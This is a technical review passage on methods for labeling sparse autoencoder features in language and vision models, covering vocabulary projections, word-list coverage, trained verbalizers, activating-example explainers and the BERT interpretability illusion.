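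The share varied widely between layers, which the averages don't show. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from near zero in the first layers to more than 50% in the last. In Gemma 2, it was high at both ends and lower in the middle. The models probably differ because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and final vectors into token scores, whereas Llama 3.1 has a separate matrix for each. A coherent list from an early layer of Gemma 2 may therefore show which token the feature recognizes rather than which one it promotes.

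To examine the input side directly, Liu and Deng compared each feature's encoder row with the model's input embeddings. This second kind of vocabulary lookup gives the tokens that should activate the feature, again without needing any text. In Llama 3.1, the share of features that passed the input-side test was very high in the first layers and negligible after the first third of the layers. Many early features that look meaningless in a token projection are therefore easy to name from their inputs.

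The figure of about a quarter depends heavily on the cutoffs. Liu and Deng set each one at the median of a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, so half of that layer's features pass any single check. The ranking of layers by pass rate is much more stable. It kept a correlation of at least 0.95 with the original ranking when they moved the cutoffs anywhere between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The spelling check also favors features that promote several forms of one word. "Nurse" and "clinic" would do badly on it, although they make a good list.

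For features that pass, the projection seems to predict a real effect. Liu and Deng took 100 of them per layer in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and found the text on which each was most active. They then set the feature's activation to zero and measured how much the logit of its top token changed. For comparison, they removed a feature of similar size that was active at the same position but had no coherent list. The feature with a coherent list had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1 logits, compared with at most 0.13 for the comparison feature. The test measures only the size of the change in the top token's logit, so it doesn't show that a label written from the whole list is right.

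Features that can't be identified from the tokens they promote can still have a definite function. Liu and Deng found some that mainly influence attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Removing one of these changed the attention pattern far more than removing a comparable feature did. Such a feature may not directly promote any particular token, in which case a label based on its top ten tokens would be arbitrary.

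### The text used to fit the lens

Plain projection depends only on the model's weights and the feature, whereas the Jacobian lens also depends on the text researchers average over. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by fitting one lens on English web text and another on Chinese web text, then using both to read the same activation vectors on 80 prompts. On one Chinese prompt about the capital of the UK, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London.

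In Ministral 3 8B, the two lenses had different top tokens on 64% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same language differed on only 1% to 10%, so most of the difference came from the language of the text. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and Chinese lenses differed on 51% to 80% of prompts. The English and German lenses differed on as many as 87% at one layer, even though the two languages share an alphabet.

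This weakens the suggestion by Gurnee and colleagues that Claude in some sense thinks in English at its intermediate layers. They asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small" and found the English word "big" in the lens. When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese word for "long". The swap is good evidence that the model uses the concept, but not about which language it thinks in, because a lens fitted on Chinese text might have given the same direction a Chinese name.

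The findings of He and colleagues also call for some caution, because they fitted each lens on 100 or 300 texts, fewer than the 1,000 that Gurnee and colleagues used, and on smaller models. Going from 100 to 300 texts hardly changed the rate of disagreement, though. They estimate that fitting on 1,000 texts would take about 110 hours on one graphics processor for Qwen3.5-9B. They also read activation vectors, not SAE features, but a feature's direction would go through the same matrix J, so its label would probably shift too.

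Different words can express the same reading. To measure how often they do, Sparse Readout Prism, a method from He and colleagues, trains an SAE on the rows of W_U instead of on activations. It writes each token's row as the sum of an average row, a limited number of shared directions and a remainder. A token's score then splits into contributions from these shared directions, which can be the same for "London" and its Chinese translation. When the English and Chinese lenses disagreed about the top token, the largest contribution came from the same direction in 44% of cases for Qwen3.5-9B and about 60% for Ministral 3 8B. Roughly half of the disagreements therefore seem to be partly due to translation, while the rest may be differences in content.

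The method also deals with a problem that affects every token list. W_U has a single row for "bug", whether it means an insect or a software fault, so a feature with "bug" at the top of its list could represent either. He et al. gave Qwen3.5-2B the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", and "bug" scored 20.37 logits higher than "insect". The shared directions accounted for 20.43 and the remainder for −0.06, and the largest contributions came from directions related to software defects. Across six models, the shared directions gave the right sign and an error below one half for only 72% to 81% of the score differences, but this was still better than any simpler method they tried.

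### A blinded check of token lists

To name the shared directions, He and colleagues gave a language model each direction's top tokens. One of the researchers then checked 99 labels in the paper's figures, covering 91 different directions, and judged 85 of the labels readable. The other 14 described the form of tokens, such as single capital letters. Only 66 of the 99 labels named a relevant group of tokens and belonged to a direction that raised or lowered the score as the figure's explanation required. One exception was a direction for "happy" and "happily", which slightly raised the score of "guilty" after a sentence about a jury.

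Because the researcher knew what each figure was supposed to show, He and colleagues added a blinded check. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the top 20 tokens of each direction, without the labels or the figures, and asked it to classify each list as coherent, mixed or a matter of token form. Three runs all agreed on 93.4% of the directions, and the majority verdict matched the researcher's rating for 81.8% of the 99 labels. Where the two differed, the model's rating was usually more favorable.

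GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether the tokens belong together without seeing the labels, so the check doesn't test whether the labels are right. Three runs of one model with the same prompt are likely to share mistakes, which makes the 81.8% more informative than the 93.4%. The directions came from examples chosen for the figures, so they weren't a random sample. They are also easy to label this way, because the SAE learned them from the token rows themselves. An SAE trained on activations has no such connection to the vocabulary, and its token lists are probably less coherent on average.

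## What a fixed word list cannot name

A lookup always returns its best match, so a feature gets a name even when the list has no suitable word for it. The name is then too broad or wrong, and a reader can't tell this from the word alone. How often this happens depends largely on coverage, the share of the concepts to be named that have an entry on the list.

### Two bridges with one name

Rao and colleagues demonstrated the problem with pairs of features from their CLIP dictionary. One feature was active on arch bridges and another on suspension bridges, but both got the name "bridge" because the list had only single words. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature got the right name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon". Prague has a well-known arch bridge and Lisbon a well-known suspension bridge, so even these names reflect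 the difference between the two features. For another pair, both named "tree", the longer list gave "christmas tree" and "tree in field", and the list without "tree" gave "ornaments" and "branches".

"Bridge" is a coarse name. It is roughly true as an activation claim but fails as an identity claim, because another feature has the same name. "Prague" is worse. A reader would expect the feature to respond to pictures of the city in general, and few would question the name because a model could plausibly represent Prague. The instructions for the survey by Rao and colleagues include a feature named "Specified", whose images have nothing obvious in common. That name is useless but less harmful than "Prague", because hardly anyone would believe it.

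These are chosen examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. But some features must share a name when the dictionary has more features than the list has words. With 64,000 features and 20,000 words, each word would name more than three features on average, even if the lookup used every word.

Haque, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *MedConcept*, tried to avoid this by making the dictionary and the list the same size. They trained SAEs on the embeddings of Merlin, a model that represents abdominal CT scans and medical text in one space. For the list, they took terms for anatomy and disease from the Unified Medical Language System, a large collection of medical vocabularies, and had ChatGPT add synonyms. They describe setting the number of features equal to the number of terms, so that each feature matches exactly one term. (The paper also gives the number of features as twice the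 length of the embedding, which would be the same number only if the list happened to have that length.)

Having as many terms as features doesn't solve the problem. The lookup still chooses the best term for each feature separately, so two features can get the same term while other terms go unused. A feature that responded to the edge of the scanner table would also get a medical term, because the list contains only medical terms.

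To check the names, Haque and colleagues took the 25 most active features for each scan and had MedGemma, a medical language model from Google, compare their names with the radiologist's report. In one dataset, the report supported a median of about 30% to 35% of the names. In the other, it supported less than 10%, and MedGemma classified more than 80% as contradicted or unsupported. Haque and colleagues attribute much of the low support to the reports, which often leave out normal and minor findings. They also acknowledge that their list can't include every disease and anatomical variant of the abdomen. The scores don't distinguish omissions in the reports from gaps in the list, so they can't show how much a better list would help.

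### How much a list covers

Measuring a word list's coverage requires knowing which concepts need names, and nobody knows that for the features of an SAE. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by using 2,400 prompts that each require a known intermediate concept. In one prompt, the model must name the boundary around an object whose gravity is strong enough to trap light. To answer "event horizon", it presumably has to represent the concept "black hole" first, which the prompt doesn't mention. Every intermediate concept takes two to four tokens in each of the five language models tested.

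Gong and colleagues read whole activation vectors rather than SAE features, so their success rates may not hold for features. Their coverage figures are still informative, because coverage depends only on the list and the concepts.

The fixed-list method in their comparison was Template Lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced together with the Jacobian lens. For each concept on the list, a language model writes 200 sentence openings that would naturally continue with that concept. Template Lens averages the activation vectors at the ends of these openings and subtracts the average for all concepts. It then corrects for directions in which activations vary a lot anyway and stores the result as the concept's direction. To read a new activation vector, it ranks all the stored concepts and the ordinary tokens by how well their directions match the vector. Gong and colleagues counted a reading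 as a success if the right concept reached the top ten at any layer in a middle range they had chosen beforehand.

The list comes from WordNet, a large English lexical database, with its 87,157 entries sorted by frequency. The first 12,800 entries, the size that Gurnee and colleagues used, cover 10.8% of the test prompts, and the first 38,400 cover 25.7%. Coverage rose by about 0.8 percentage points per thousand entries at first, then by about 0.6. Even if the remaining 48,757 entries added coverage at the later rate, the full list would cover only about 54% of the prompts.

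These figures count only exact matches, so a concept doesn't count as covered if the list has only a synonym for it. The matching rule can make a large difference. *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (Sebastian, Hoppe and colleagues, 2026) linked the German keywords of a colonial photo archive to the Art and Architecture Thesaurus, a standard vocabulary for museums and archives. Exact matching linked 193 of the 8,124 keywords, or 2.4%. Reducing inflected words to their dictionary forms raised the total to 1,429, or 17.6%.

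The 1,429 keywords applied to 56.2% of the photos, a much higher share, partly because a photo needs only one matching keyword. A list can therefore seem adequate when one counts photos, even if it covers concepts poorly. Coverage of concepts matters more for naming a dictionary, because a rare feature needs a name as much as a common one.

Low coverage can make a naming method look worse than it is. The success rate with a fixed list is a product:

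success rate = coverage × success rate on the covered concepts

For Llama 3.1 8B, Template Lens had a success rate of 19.9% with the 38,400-entry list. Dividing this by the list's coverage of 25.7% shows that the method found about 77% of the concepts it could have found. The same calculation gives 82% to 91% for the other four models.

A complete list would probably fall short of 77%, though. When Gong and colleagues added the missing concept for every prompt, the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 67.5%, which implies about 64% on the concepts that the list had lacked. Those concepts are probably rarer on average, and they also seem to be harder to read.

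### Why the right name is missing

The simplest reason a word list can't name a feature is that the concept isn't on it, as with "arch bridge". Adding an entry solves this, if someone thinks of it.

A token projection uses the model's own vocabulary as its word list, so researchers can't just add an entry. The output matrix has a row for "black" but none for "black hole". On the prompt about the event horizon, the Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token would fit "black coffee" equally well. The problem also affects single words. In about 37% of the test prompts, the concept was one written word that the models split into several tokens, such as "blackmail".

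Combining the directions of the separate tokens doesn't work well either. A sum or an average ignores order, so "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same direction. Gong and colleagues tested averaging on 500 words that are normally one token, which they split in two, for example "airport" into "air" and "port". Among the 500 whole words, the one closest to the average of the two parts was the right one in only 23% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. When they instead ran the model on both parts and took a direction from its later activations, the closest word was right in at least 98% of cases for every model. The models evidently combine the tokens into a single concept, but the output matrix has no row for a concept such as "black hole".

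A word can also be on the list but have a poor embedding. Sebastian and colleagues examined this in three archives of historical photos. For each term in the thesaurus, they measured how similar its photos were to one another in CLIP's space, and how close the term's text embedding was to the average of its photos. The two measures were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). For terms such as "featherwork", "mineheads" and "fishing tackle", the photos formed a tight cluster but the term's text embedding was far from it.

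In two of the archives, search results were worst for terms whose photos formed a tight cluster far from the word. These terms scored 0.027 and 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards relevant photos near the top of the results, compared with 0.051 and 0.044 for terms whose photos were far from the word but scattered. Sebastian and colleagues explain that a few scattered photos fall close to the word by chance, while a tight cluster in the wrong place misses the top results entirely. In the third archive, the scattered terms did slightly worse.

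Their study is about searching for photos, but the same thing could easily happen in a lookup. An SAE might well learn a feature for a tight cluster of photos, and the lookup would then return a closer word instead of the correct one. A longer list wouldn't help. Training CLIP further on the archives raised the average search score from 0.114 to about 0.25, mainly by bringing words and photos closer together. But this changes the model, so the SAE and its labels would have to be redone.

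Finally, some features have no natural word. They may track a token's position in a line, a piece of formatting or, as in Gurnee and colleagues' example, the first digit of a page range. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma 3 that is active at the start of words such as "guarana", "Gucci" and "Guillaume". It is easy to describe as "words that begin with gu", but a list of concepts is unlikely to include that phrase. A lookup might return "Gucci", and a reader would think the feature was about fashion.

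### Testing a vocabulary without knowing the concepts

Another way to test a vocabulary is to check whether a model's answers depend on anything outside it. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) does something close to this for image classifiers, with lists of 150 to 300 words. It represents each word as a direction in CLIP's space and uses linear maps to translate between that space and the classifier's activations.

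They look for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of words that is enough to keep the classifier's prediction when they erase all the other words from the embedding. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. Before searching for small sets, they try the whole vocabulary, and they leave out every image for which even that doesn't work. Write z for the image's embedding, k for the prediction, V for the vocabulary and erase(z, S) for the embedding without the words in S. The vocabulary then has to meet two conditions:

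prediction from erase(z, nothing) = k

prediction from erase(z, V) ≠ k

Canizales and colleagues use this rule to select images, but it can also test the vocabulary. If a classifier still outputs "truck" after all 300 words are erased, something outside the list must have been enough to produce that answer, so the list is too short or has the wrong words.

Two of their three erasure methods meet the first condition almost automatically, because they leave the embedding alone when there is nothing to erase. The third method, based on SpLiCE, first rebuilds the embedding from a few words on the list. With 200 words and VGG19, an older image classifier, this rebuilding alone often changed the prediction. In many cases no images remained, and Canizales and colleagues stopped using the method for that classifier. The list may have lacked words needed to preserve VGG19's predictions, but the limit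 on the number of words and the translation into CLIP's space also lose information.

The second condition only works for short lists. One of the methods removes everything in the embedding that lies along the erased words. In a space of 512 dimensions, 512 independent directions are enough to reach every point, so erasing a list of 20,000 words would leave nothing of the embedding. The prediction would then usually change, even if the words were irrelevant. Short lists also keep the search manageable, because even 300 words have 2³⁰⁰ possible subsets.

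Some explanations contain odd words. For images that CLIP correctly classified as ships, one common explanation combined "boat", "sea" and "wreck" with "sausage". For satellite images of annual crops, "fairy" and "coal" were among the most common words. Canizales and colleagues treat irrelevant words as a sign that the classifier relies on irrelevant features. That may be right, but the vocabulary has only 150 words, so "sausage" could also be the closest available name for something relevant, as "prague" was for an arch bridge.

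### Longer lists and cutoffs

Rao and colleagues suggest choosing a vocabulary that suits the images the SAE was trained on. This should help with specialized concepts, but someone still has to anticipate those concepts. Even an expert vocabulary has gaps, as the medical list of Haque and colleagues shows.

Lengthening the list soon becomes impractical. All two-word combinations of 20,000 words would make 400 million entries. For a dictionary of 8,192 features, the lookup would need more than three trillion cosines, and most of the phrases would be meaningless. The best match expected by chance would also rise, from a cosine of about 0.13 to about 0.18 in a space of 1,024 dimensions. For Template Lens, each new entry also needs its own 200 sentence openings. According to Gong and colleagues, building its list takes 20 to 30 hours on one graphics processor, and the texts cost $1,500 to $2,000.

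A cutoff like the one Zaigrajew and colleagues used allows a feature to be left unnamed. It would probably remove names like "Specified", but it doesn't reliably remove coarse ones. In the earlier two-dimensional example, "bridge" would pass almost any cutoff, although "arch bridge" fitted the feature much better. A cutoff also removes correct names if the words have poor embeddings. It also helps to look for words that several features share, because a shared word is often too coarse for at least one of them.

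### Proposing candidates and scoring them

Concept Lens, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, makes a new list for each reading:

1. It takes tokens that the Jacobian lens ranks highly, such as "black", and has the language model complete each one into a concept, with the original prompt as context.
2. For each candidate, the model reads a fixed text that tells it to remember the concept and then states that the capital of France is Paris. The activations during the sentence about Paris, minus their usual average, give a direction for the candidate.
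3. It ranks the candidates and the ordinary tokens together by how well their directions match the original activation vector.

On the prompt about the event horizon, "black hole" came first. Gong and colleagues also tried the method with R-lens, a variant of the Jacobian lens that gives better readings in early layers. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Method | Right concept among the candidates | Right concept in the top ten | In the top ten if always a candidate |
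|---|---|---|---|
| Template Lens, 38,400 entries | 25.7% | 21.7% | 74.0% |
| Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens | 43.5% | 36.6% | 89.0% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 61.7% | 54.5% | 89.9% |

Both stages improve on the fixed list, but coverage is still the main limit. When Concept Lens fails, it is usually because the right concept was not among the candidates.

The directions also have some effect on the model's answers. When Gong and colleagues replaced one concept's direction with another's, the answer fitting the new concept reached the top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, depending on the model and the lens. With directions from Template Lens, this happened in 7% to 28% of trials.

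The success rates are somewhat generous, because the right concept has to reach the top ten at only one layer, out of 26 for Llama 3.1 8B. Even so, a random ranking would succeed less than 0.1% of the time. Some of the failures may not be due to the method, because a model may not represent the intermediate concept on every prompt.

A more serious difficulty for naming features is that the candidate concepts come largely from the prompt. Gong and colleagues tested this by having the models propose concepts from the prompt alone, without any token from the lens. The average success rate with R-lens fell only from 54.5% to 47.2%, and for Qwen3.6-27B it rose from 40.3% to 52.8%. An SAE feature has no prompt, so its candidates would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from texts that activate the feature. The scoring stage could probably work with the feature's direction alone.

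### Training a model to describe a direction

Another option is to do without a list of candidates and have a language model describe the feature's direction in its own words. Meng and colleagues trained Gemma 3 to do this. Their method, SAEVerbalizer, gives the model a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation, and adds the feature's decoder direction to the activation vectors of some of the prompt's tokens:

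h′ = h + α n v

Here h is the token's activation vector, v is the decoder direction scaled to length one, n is the average length of the activation vectors at those tokens, and α sets the strength, usually 0.2. The direction is the only information about the feature that the model receives. Meng and colleagues left the layers up to this point unchanged and trained the later ones to produce a known label for each feature.

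The known labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website with automatically written feature labels. A language model first filtered out features whose activating examples had no clear pattern or whose labels didn't fit the examples. The SAEs were from *Gemma Scope 2* and had about 262,000 features each. To test the trained models, Meng and colleagues took 1,000 features per SAE that had passed the same filter but weren't in the training data. Another language model then judged whether the new label agreed with the one from Neuronpedia. With 12,000 training examples, the rates of agreement were:

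| Model | About 25% of the way through the layers | About 50% | About 65% | About 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 19.6% | 18.7% | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 48.1% | 39.4% | 40.3% | 24.5% |

Larger models did better at every depth, and early layers mostly did better than late ones. Meng and colleagues suggest that the model has more layers left to process a direction from an early layer, though each column also involves different SAEs. Another possible reason is that the labels describe inputs, and early features tend to have more recognizable inputs than late ones.

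For the best combination, the early layer of the 27B model, agreement was 1.6% without training, 36.4% with 1,500 training examples and 52.3% with 48,000. It reached 80.5% on a smaller set of features from the beginning of the dictionary that had passed a stricter filter. The first features in a Matryoshka SAE tend to be the most general, and general features are probably easier to describe from their directions.

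Once trained, the model needs only one short run per feature and no search through a corpus. It also worked on a different SAE for the same layer, with 64.4% agreement on that SAE's test set, so a new dictionary doesn't necessarily require retraining.

The main weakness is that the reference labels were written from activating examples. The rates therefore measure agreement with another method, and either label can be wrong. For one feature, Neuronpedia's label was about lasting and eternal states, while the trained model wrote "forever". The most strongly activating token in every example was "forever", so the new label is more exact. In other cases the model may have learned mistakes from the reference labels. The test also left out features without a good reference label, which are probably harder, so agreement over the whole dictionary would probably be lower.

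The references also describe what activates a feature, so the model learns in training to guess this from what the feature adds. For the business feature that promotes "war", "business" would count as a correct label and "war" as a wrong one.

A model that writes labels in free text doesn't leave a blank either. Meng and colleagues reversed some of the directions, giving the model −v instead of v. SAE activations are never negative, so a reversed direction normally isn't a feature. The model still wrote fluent labels, such as "lesson plan" for the reverse of a feature about lessons learned. Meng and colleagues take these cases as a sign that the model responds to the direction and hasn't just memorized a label for each feature. But the same cases also mean that a fluent label isn't evidence that a direction has a meaning.

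Natural language autoencoders (Fraser-Taliente et al., 2026) apply a similar idea to whole activation vectors. In this method, a model learns to write descriptions from which the original vector can be reconstructed. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every statement in the description is true. In Patchscopes, an earlier method, a model describes an injected activation, and Gong and colleagues also cite evidence that familiar word associations can override what that activation contains. Since a whole activation vector usually combines many features, a description of it isn't a label for any one of them.

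## Labeling a feature from the inputs that activate it

The reference labels that Meng and colleagues used came from activating examples. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe GPT-2 neurons from such examples, and others soon applied the method to SAE features. Such a label is mainly a claim about which inputs activate the neuron or feature.

### From a corpus to a label

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the method that later studies have followed. It has four steps:

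1. They ran ten million tokens of web text through the model and its SAE, in pieces of 256 tokens, and recorded the features' activations.
2. For each feature, they chose examples of 32 tokens from the texts on which it was active.
3. They put double angle brackets around the active tokens and listed the strength of each activation after the example.
4. They gave the examples to the explainer, usually Llama 3.1 70B, and asked for a short description of the pattern.

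One worked example in the explainer's prompt has brackets around "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Without the brackets, the explainer would have to guess which part of each sentence matters. The activations for the words in "over the moon" are 5, 6 and 9, and the last word in each of the other two phrases also has one of the highest activations, so the feature seems to respond more strongly as the idiom becomes recognizable.

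The label depends on which examples are chosen in the second step. Suppose 100 texts activate a feature for hospitals. Thirty of them are about emergency rooms, including the ten that activate it most strongly. An explainer that sees only those ten will probably write "emergency rooms", which has a recall of 30%. The label will still look perfect if someone tests it only on the strongest texts.

Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing examples on just over 500 features. A language model used each label to predict where the feature was active, on texts from all ten levels of activation strength. Labels from the strongest examples were concise and good at excluding texts on which the feature was inactive, but they often missed weaker activations. Labels from random activating examples, or from examples spread evenly over the levels, did better on average. However, both of these methods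 can give the explainer such a mixed set of examples that it writes a label too broad to be useful.

A compromise is to show the explainer both the strongest examples and examples from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the strongest and five from each quarter of the range. It takes the examples for writing labels and those for testing them from separate sets of articles, so a label can't score well just by describing the articles it came from.

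If every activating example of the hospital feature is in formal English, the explainer can't determine whether the formality matters. Adding a few non-activating examples in formal English would show that formality alone doesn't activate the feature.

The other choices seem to matter less. Labels improved when Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer more examples, but asking it to reason step by step made no significant difference, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was not much better than Llama 3.1 70B. The length of the examples had no significant effect on the scores either, although they acknowledge that 32 tokens are too few to identify features with complex patterns. The explainer can also use evidence about the feature's effect on the output. In an earlier version of the prompt, the research group EleutherAI had the explainer list the tokens that the feature promotes before writing its label.

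### A recipe for text and one for medical images

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use a simple version of the method. For each feature, they give a language model ten random phrases that activate it and ten that don't, and the model writes a label for what only the first ten share. To analyze collections of text, they run documents through Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE with 65,536 features, and use the labels of the active features as tags. When they compared answers from ten AI models, for example, the tags suggested that xAI's Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than the others.

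Most of the labels came from Goodfire, the company that trained the SAE, which had already published 61,521 of them. The researchers applied their own recipe only where accuracy mattered most, such as to the 200 features that differed most between two sets of answers. They also had a language model check each conclusion against the answers. Goodfire's list has no labels for about 4,000 features, possibly because the company removed many it considered harmful, and an auditor would probably want to look at those first.

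The same approach works for images if the explainer model accepts them as input. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on the embeddings of 909,873 CT and MRI images. The embeddings came from two vision models, the general-purpose DINOv3 and the biomedical BiomedParse. For each feature to be labeled, they took the 20 images that activated it most and kept the five that were least alike. This is sensible because the images are slices of only 1,844 scans, about 500 per scan, so the top 20 could easily be neighboring slices from one patient. MedGemma then wrote a label from the five images and their metadata, such as the type of scan and the patient's age group.

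To check the labels, Wesp and colleagues gave the same five images to a separate run of MedGemma, together with the correct label and four labels of other features. It ranked the correct label first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected by chance. The labels therefore describe their images, but the judge saw no new images, so the test doesn't measure whether a label predicts what else activates the feature. The wrong labels came from randomly chosen features and may have been easy to rule out. From several thousand features, they also tested only the 100 per model whose top images were most consistent in which organs they showed, so the typical label is probably worse.

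### The BERT illusion

The best-known warning about activating examples is older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a Google language model that can represent a sentence as a vector of 768 numbers. They ran 624,712 sentences through it from four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering task, a random sample of Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. They treated each position in the vector as a neuron and, for each neuron, looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in each dataset.

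On the Quora questions, neuron 221 activated most strongly on questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. On the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date, including one about plans for a new football stadium and another about an air battle in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Anyone who had seen only one of these lists could have labeled the neuron confidently, but each list would have led to an unrelated label.

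To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators read sets of ten sentences and look for a pattern in each set. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether it contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in BERT's space, or randomly chosen sentences.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
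|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Furthest along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four datasets, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. This average may come from rather few neurons, because the 25 sets are divided among the datasets. The top sentences for random directions showed a pattern as often as those for neurons, even though there is no particular reason to expect BERT to use a random direction. A clear pattern in the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a meaning of its own.

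Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that each dataset covers only a small part of the language and occupies its own region of BERT's space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its vector with high accuracy. The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster. For example, suppose the space has two dimensions and the neuron is the first coordinate. If questions about songs lie around (3, 2) and sentences beginning with a date lie around (3, −2), both groups have a value of 3, so each is at the top in its own dataset, although the neuron represents neither songs nor dates. In support of this explanation, the measurements showed that the top sentences were more like close neighbors in the full space for neurons with a pattern than for neurons without one.

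The third explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per direction and another found 1.6. Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, but the illusion remained when the researchers left them out.

For each neuron in BERT, "An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" divided the sentences into five groups by activation and counted how often common words occurred in each group. Within a single dataset, the count rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of all pairs of a neuron and a word, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs. This is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets, so BERT has some directions with a stable meaning, but most of the associations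 found in one dataset don't carry over to the others.

### Wider corpora and sparser features

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Later pipelines mostly use a single corpus that mixes many kinds of writing, such as the web text used by Paulo and colleagues. Sampling across activation levels also helps, because a pattern found only in the sentences that activate the feature most strongly will not appear in the weaker examples.

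SAE features should also be less prone to the illusion than BERT's neurons. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so every dataset has ten top-activating sentences, whereas an SAE feature is zero on most texts and may have no activating examples in an unrelated dataset.

More recent evidence suggests that the corpus still matters. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) labeled features of two language models with texts from four corpora and scored how well each label predicted the feature's activations. The average score varied little between corpora, but the scores of individual features varied a great deal. On one kind of score, the ten best features on the Pile, a large mixed corpus, overlapped less than chance would predict with the ten best on C4, a corpus of general web text. With about 250 features, chance gives an average overlap of only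 0.4 features, so falling below it means little, but a reliable score should have produced a much larger overlap.

A different random choice of examples from the same corpus had a similar effect. By automatic measures, the wording of the labels stayed similar even when the scores changed, so this isn't a second BERT illusion, and the instability may lie mostly in the scoring. Still, one set of examples is a poor basis for deciding which features have trustworthy labels.

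### Silent features and the cost of the search

A feature that is never active on the corpus gets no examples and therefore no label. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features were never active on their ten million tokens, and that 30%, including these, were active no more than 200 times. When they ran the text in pieces of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, only 5% were never active. With the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, the share fell to 1% even with 256-token pieces. A feature can therefore seem dead because the corpus is unsuitable or the pieces of text are too short.

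Requiring a minimum number of examples excludes more features. When van der Ben and colleagues required exactly ten activating examples, they lost 51% of their features for Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model. Their corpora were small, at 320,000 tokens each, but the number of examples grows only in proportion to the size of the corpus. If a feature is active once in ten million tokens, finding ten examples takes about 100 million tokens.

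One run through the corpus can collect activating examples for every feature in the SAE, but the explainer needs a separate prompt for each one. In 2024, EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 or $8,500, depending on the explainer, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Both new estimates are under a cent per feature, so the explainer's cost is no longer a serious obstacle to basic labeling. Rare features are harder to label because they require a run through a larger corpus.

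Generating examples could replace part of the search. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) has a model write 64 texts for each feature and keeps the 16 that activate the feature most. The baseline is the 16 strongest examples from ten million tokens of ordinary text, with at most one per document. The generated texts led to far more refusals, mainly for the rarest quarter of features, which most need generated examples. Of the 128 features in that group that could be scored from corpus examples, only 97 could be scored from generated ones.

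### Testing a label and revising it

A basic pipeline stops when the explainer has written its label. If the label is wrong, the explainer never finds out. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, add a loop of experiments. GPT-5 reads a feature's ten strongest examples and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a text that should activate the feature if the explanation is right, and the program runs this text through the model and measures the activation. GPT-5 can then do one of four things:

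- accept the explanation, if the activation is as strong as predicted;
- reject it, if repeated tests fail;
- refine it, if the text activates the feature only partly;
- keep it for the moment and try a different text, if the result contradicts it.

The final label combines all the explanations that GPT-5 accepted, so a feature with several meanings can have a label with several parts. One feature of Qwen3-4B is active on "amnesty" but also on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong". A one-sentence label would probably cover only one of these groups or be so vague that it covered almost anything.

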